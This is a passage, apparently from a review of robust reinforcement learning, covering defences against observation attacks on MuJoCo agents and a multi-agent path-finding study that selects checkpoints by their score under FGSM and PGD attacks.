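| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The gains under attack are large on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper and HalfCheetah they are about 140 points, well within the spread between episodes. PROTECTED was designed for attacks that start and stop. In further tests on Ant, where the attacker switched PA-AD on and off, it earned more reward on average than the fixed policies.

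The agent has to find its best policy by trial and error, which took up to 800 episodes. At 1,000 steps each, that could be 800,000 steps under attack, which is within the range VALT needed to train a whole policy. A real robot might fall many times before it settled on the right policy. It would also need to measure its own reward while running.

### Selecting a checkpoint by its attacked score

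Training produces many policies, and a researcher can save some as checkpoints and keep the one that does best under attack. Ahmed (2026) did this in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* for four agents that share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Every four rounds of training, Ahmed attacked the current policy with FGSM and PGD at two budgets and scored it by the average share of agents that reached their goals.

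Choosing a checkpoint by clean success usually returned an early and rather fragile one, while choosing by attacked success returned a later one that did slightly worse without an attack and substantially better in the worst case. Ahmed does not give separate figures for this effect. The full method, which also trained on attacked observations and included SA-PPO's penalty, raised success in the worst test from 2.5% to 59.2%. Clean success hardly changed, going from 95.8% to 96.7%.

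The selector's scores depend on the strength of its attacks, and one of them may have been weak. Ahmed reports that a single FGSM step at a budget of 0.20 reduced the ordinary policy's success to 2.5%, while ten-step PGD at the same budget left it at 72.5%, even with five random restarts. Ten steps should normally do at least as much damage as one, so PGD, which supplied half of the selector's score, was probably missing harmful perturbations. Each score also used only eight episodes per attack setting, but the final tests used new episodes, so lucky selections did not bias them.

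The same selection could be applied to checkpoints or seeds from ordinary training, with the attack used only to choose a policy and not to train it. Ahmed did not try this. The gain would depend on how widely the returns of ordinary policies vary under attack. If the attacked returns of ordinary Hopper policies followed a normal distribution with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 200, the best of 20 would score about 770 on average, less than half of the 1,652 that CAR-PPO reached with a defence.
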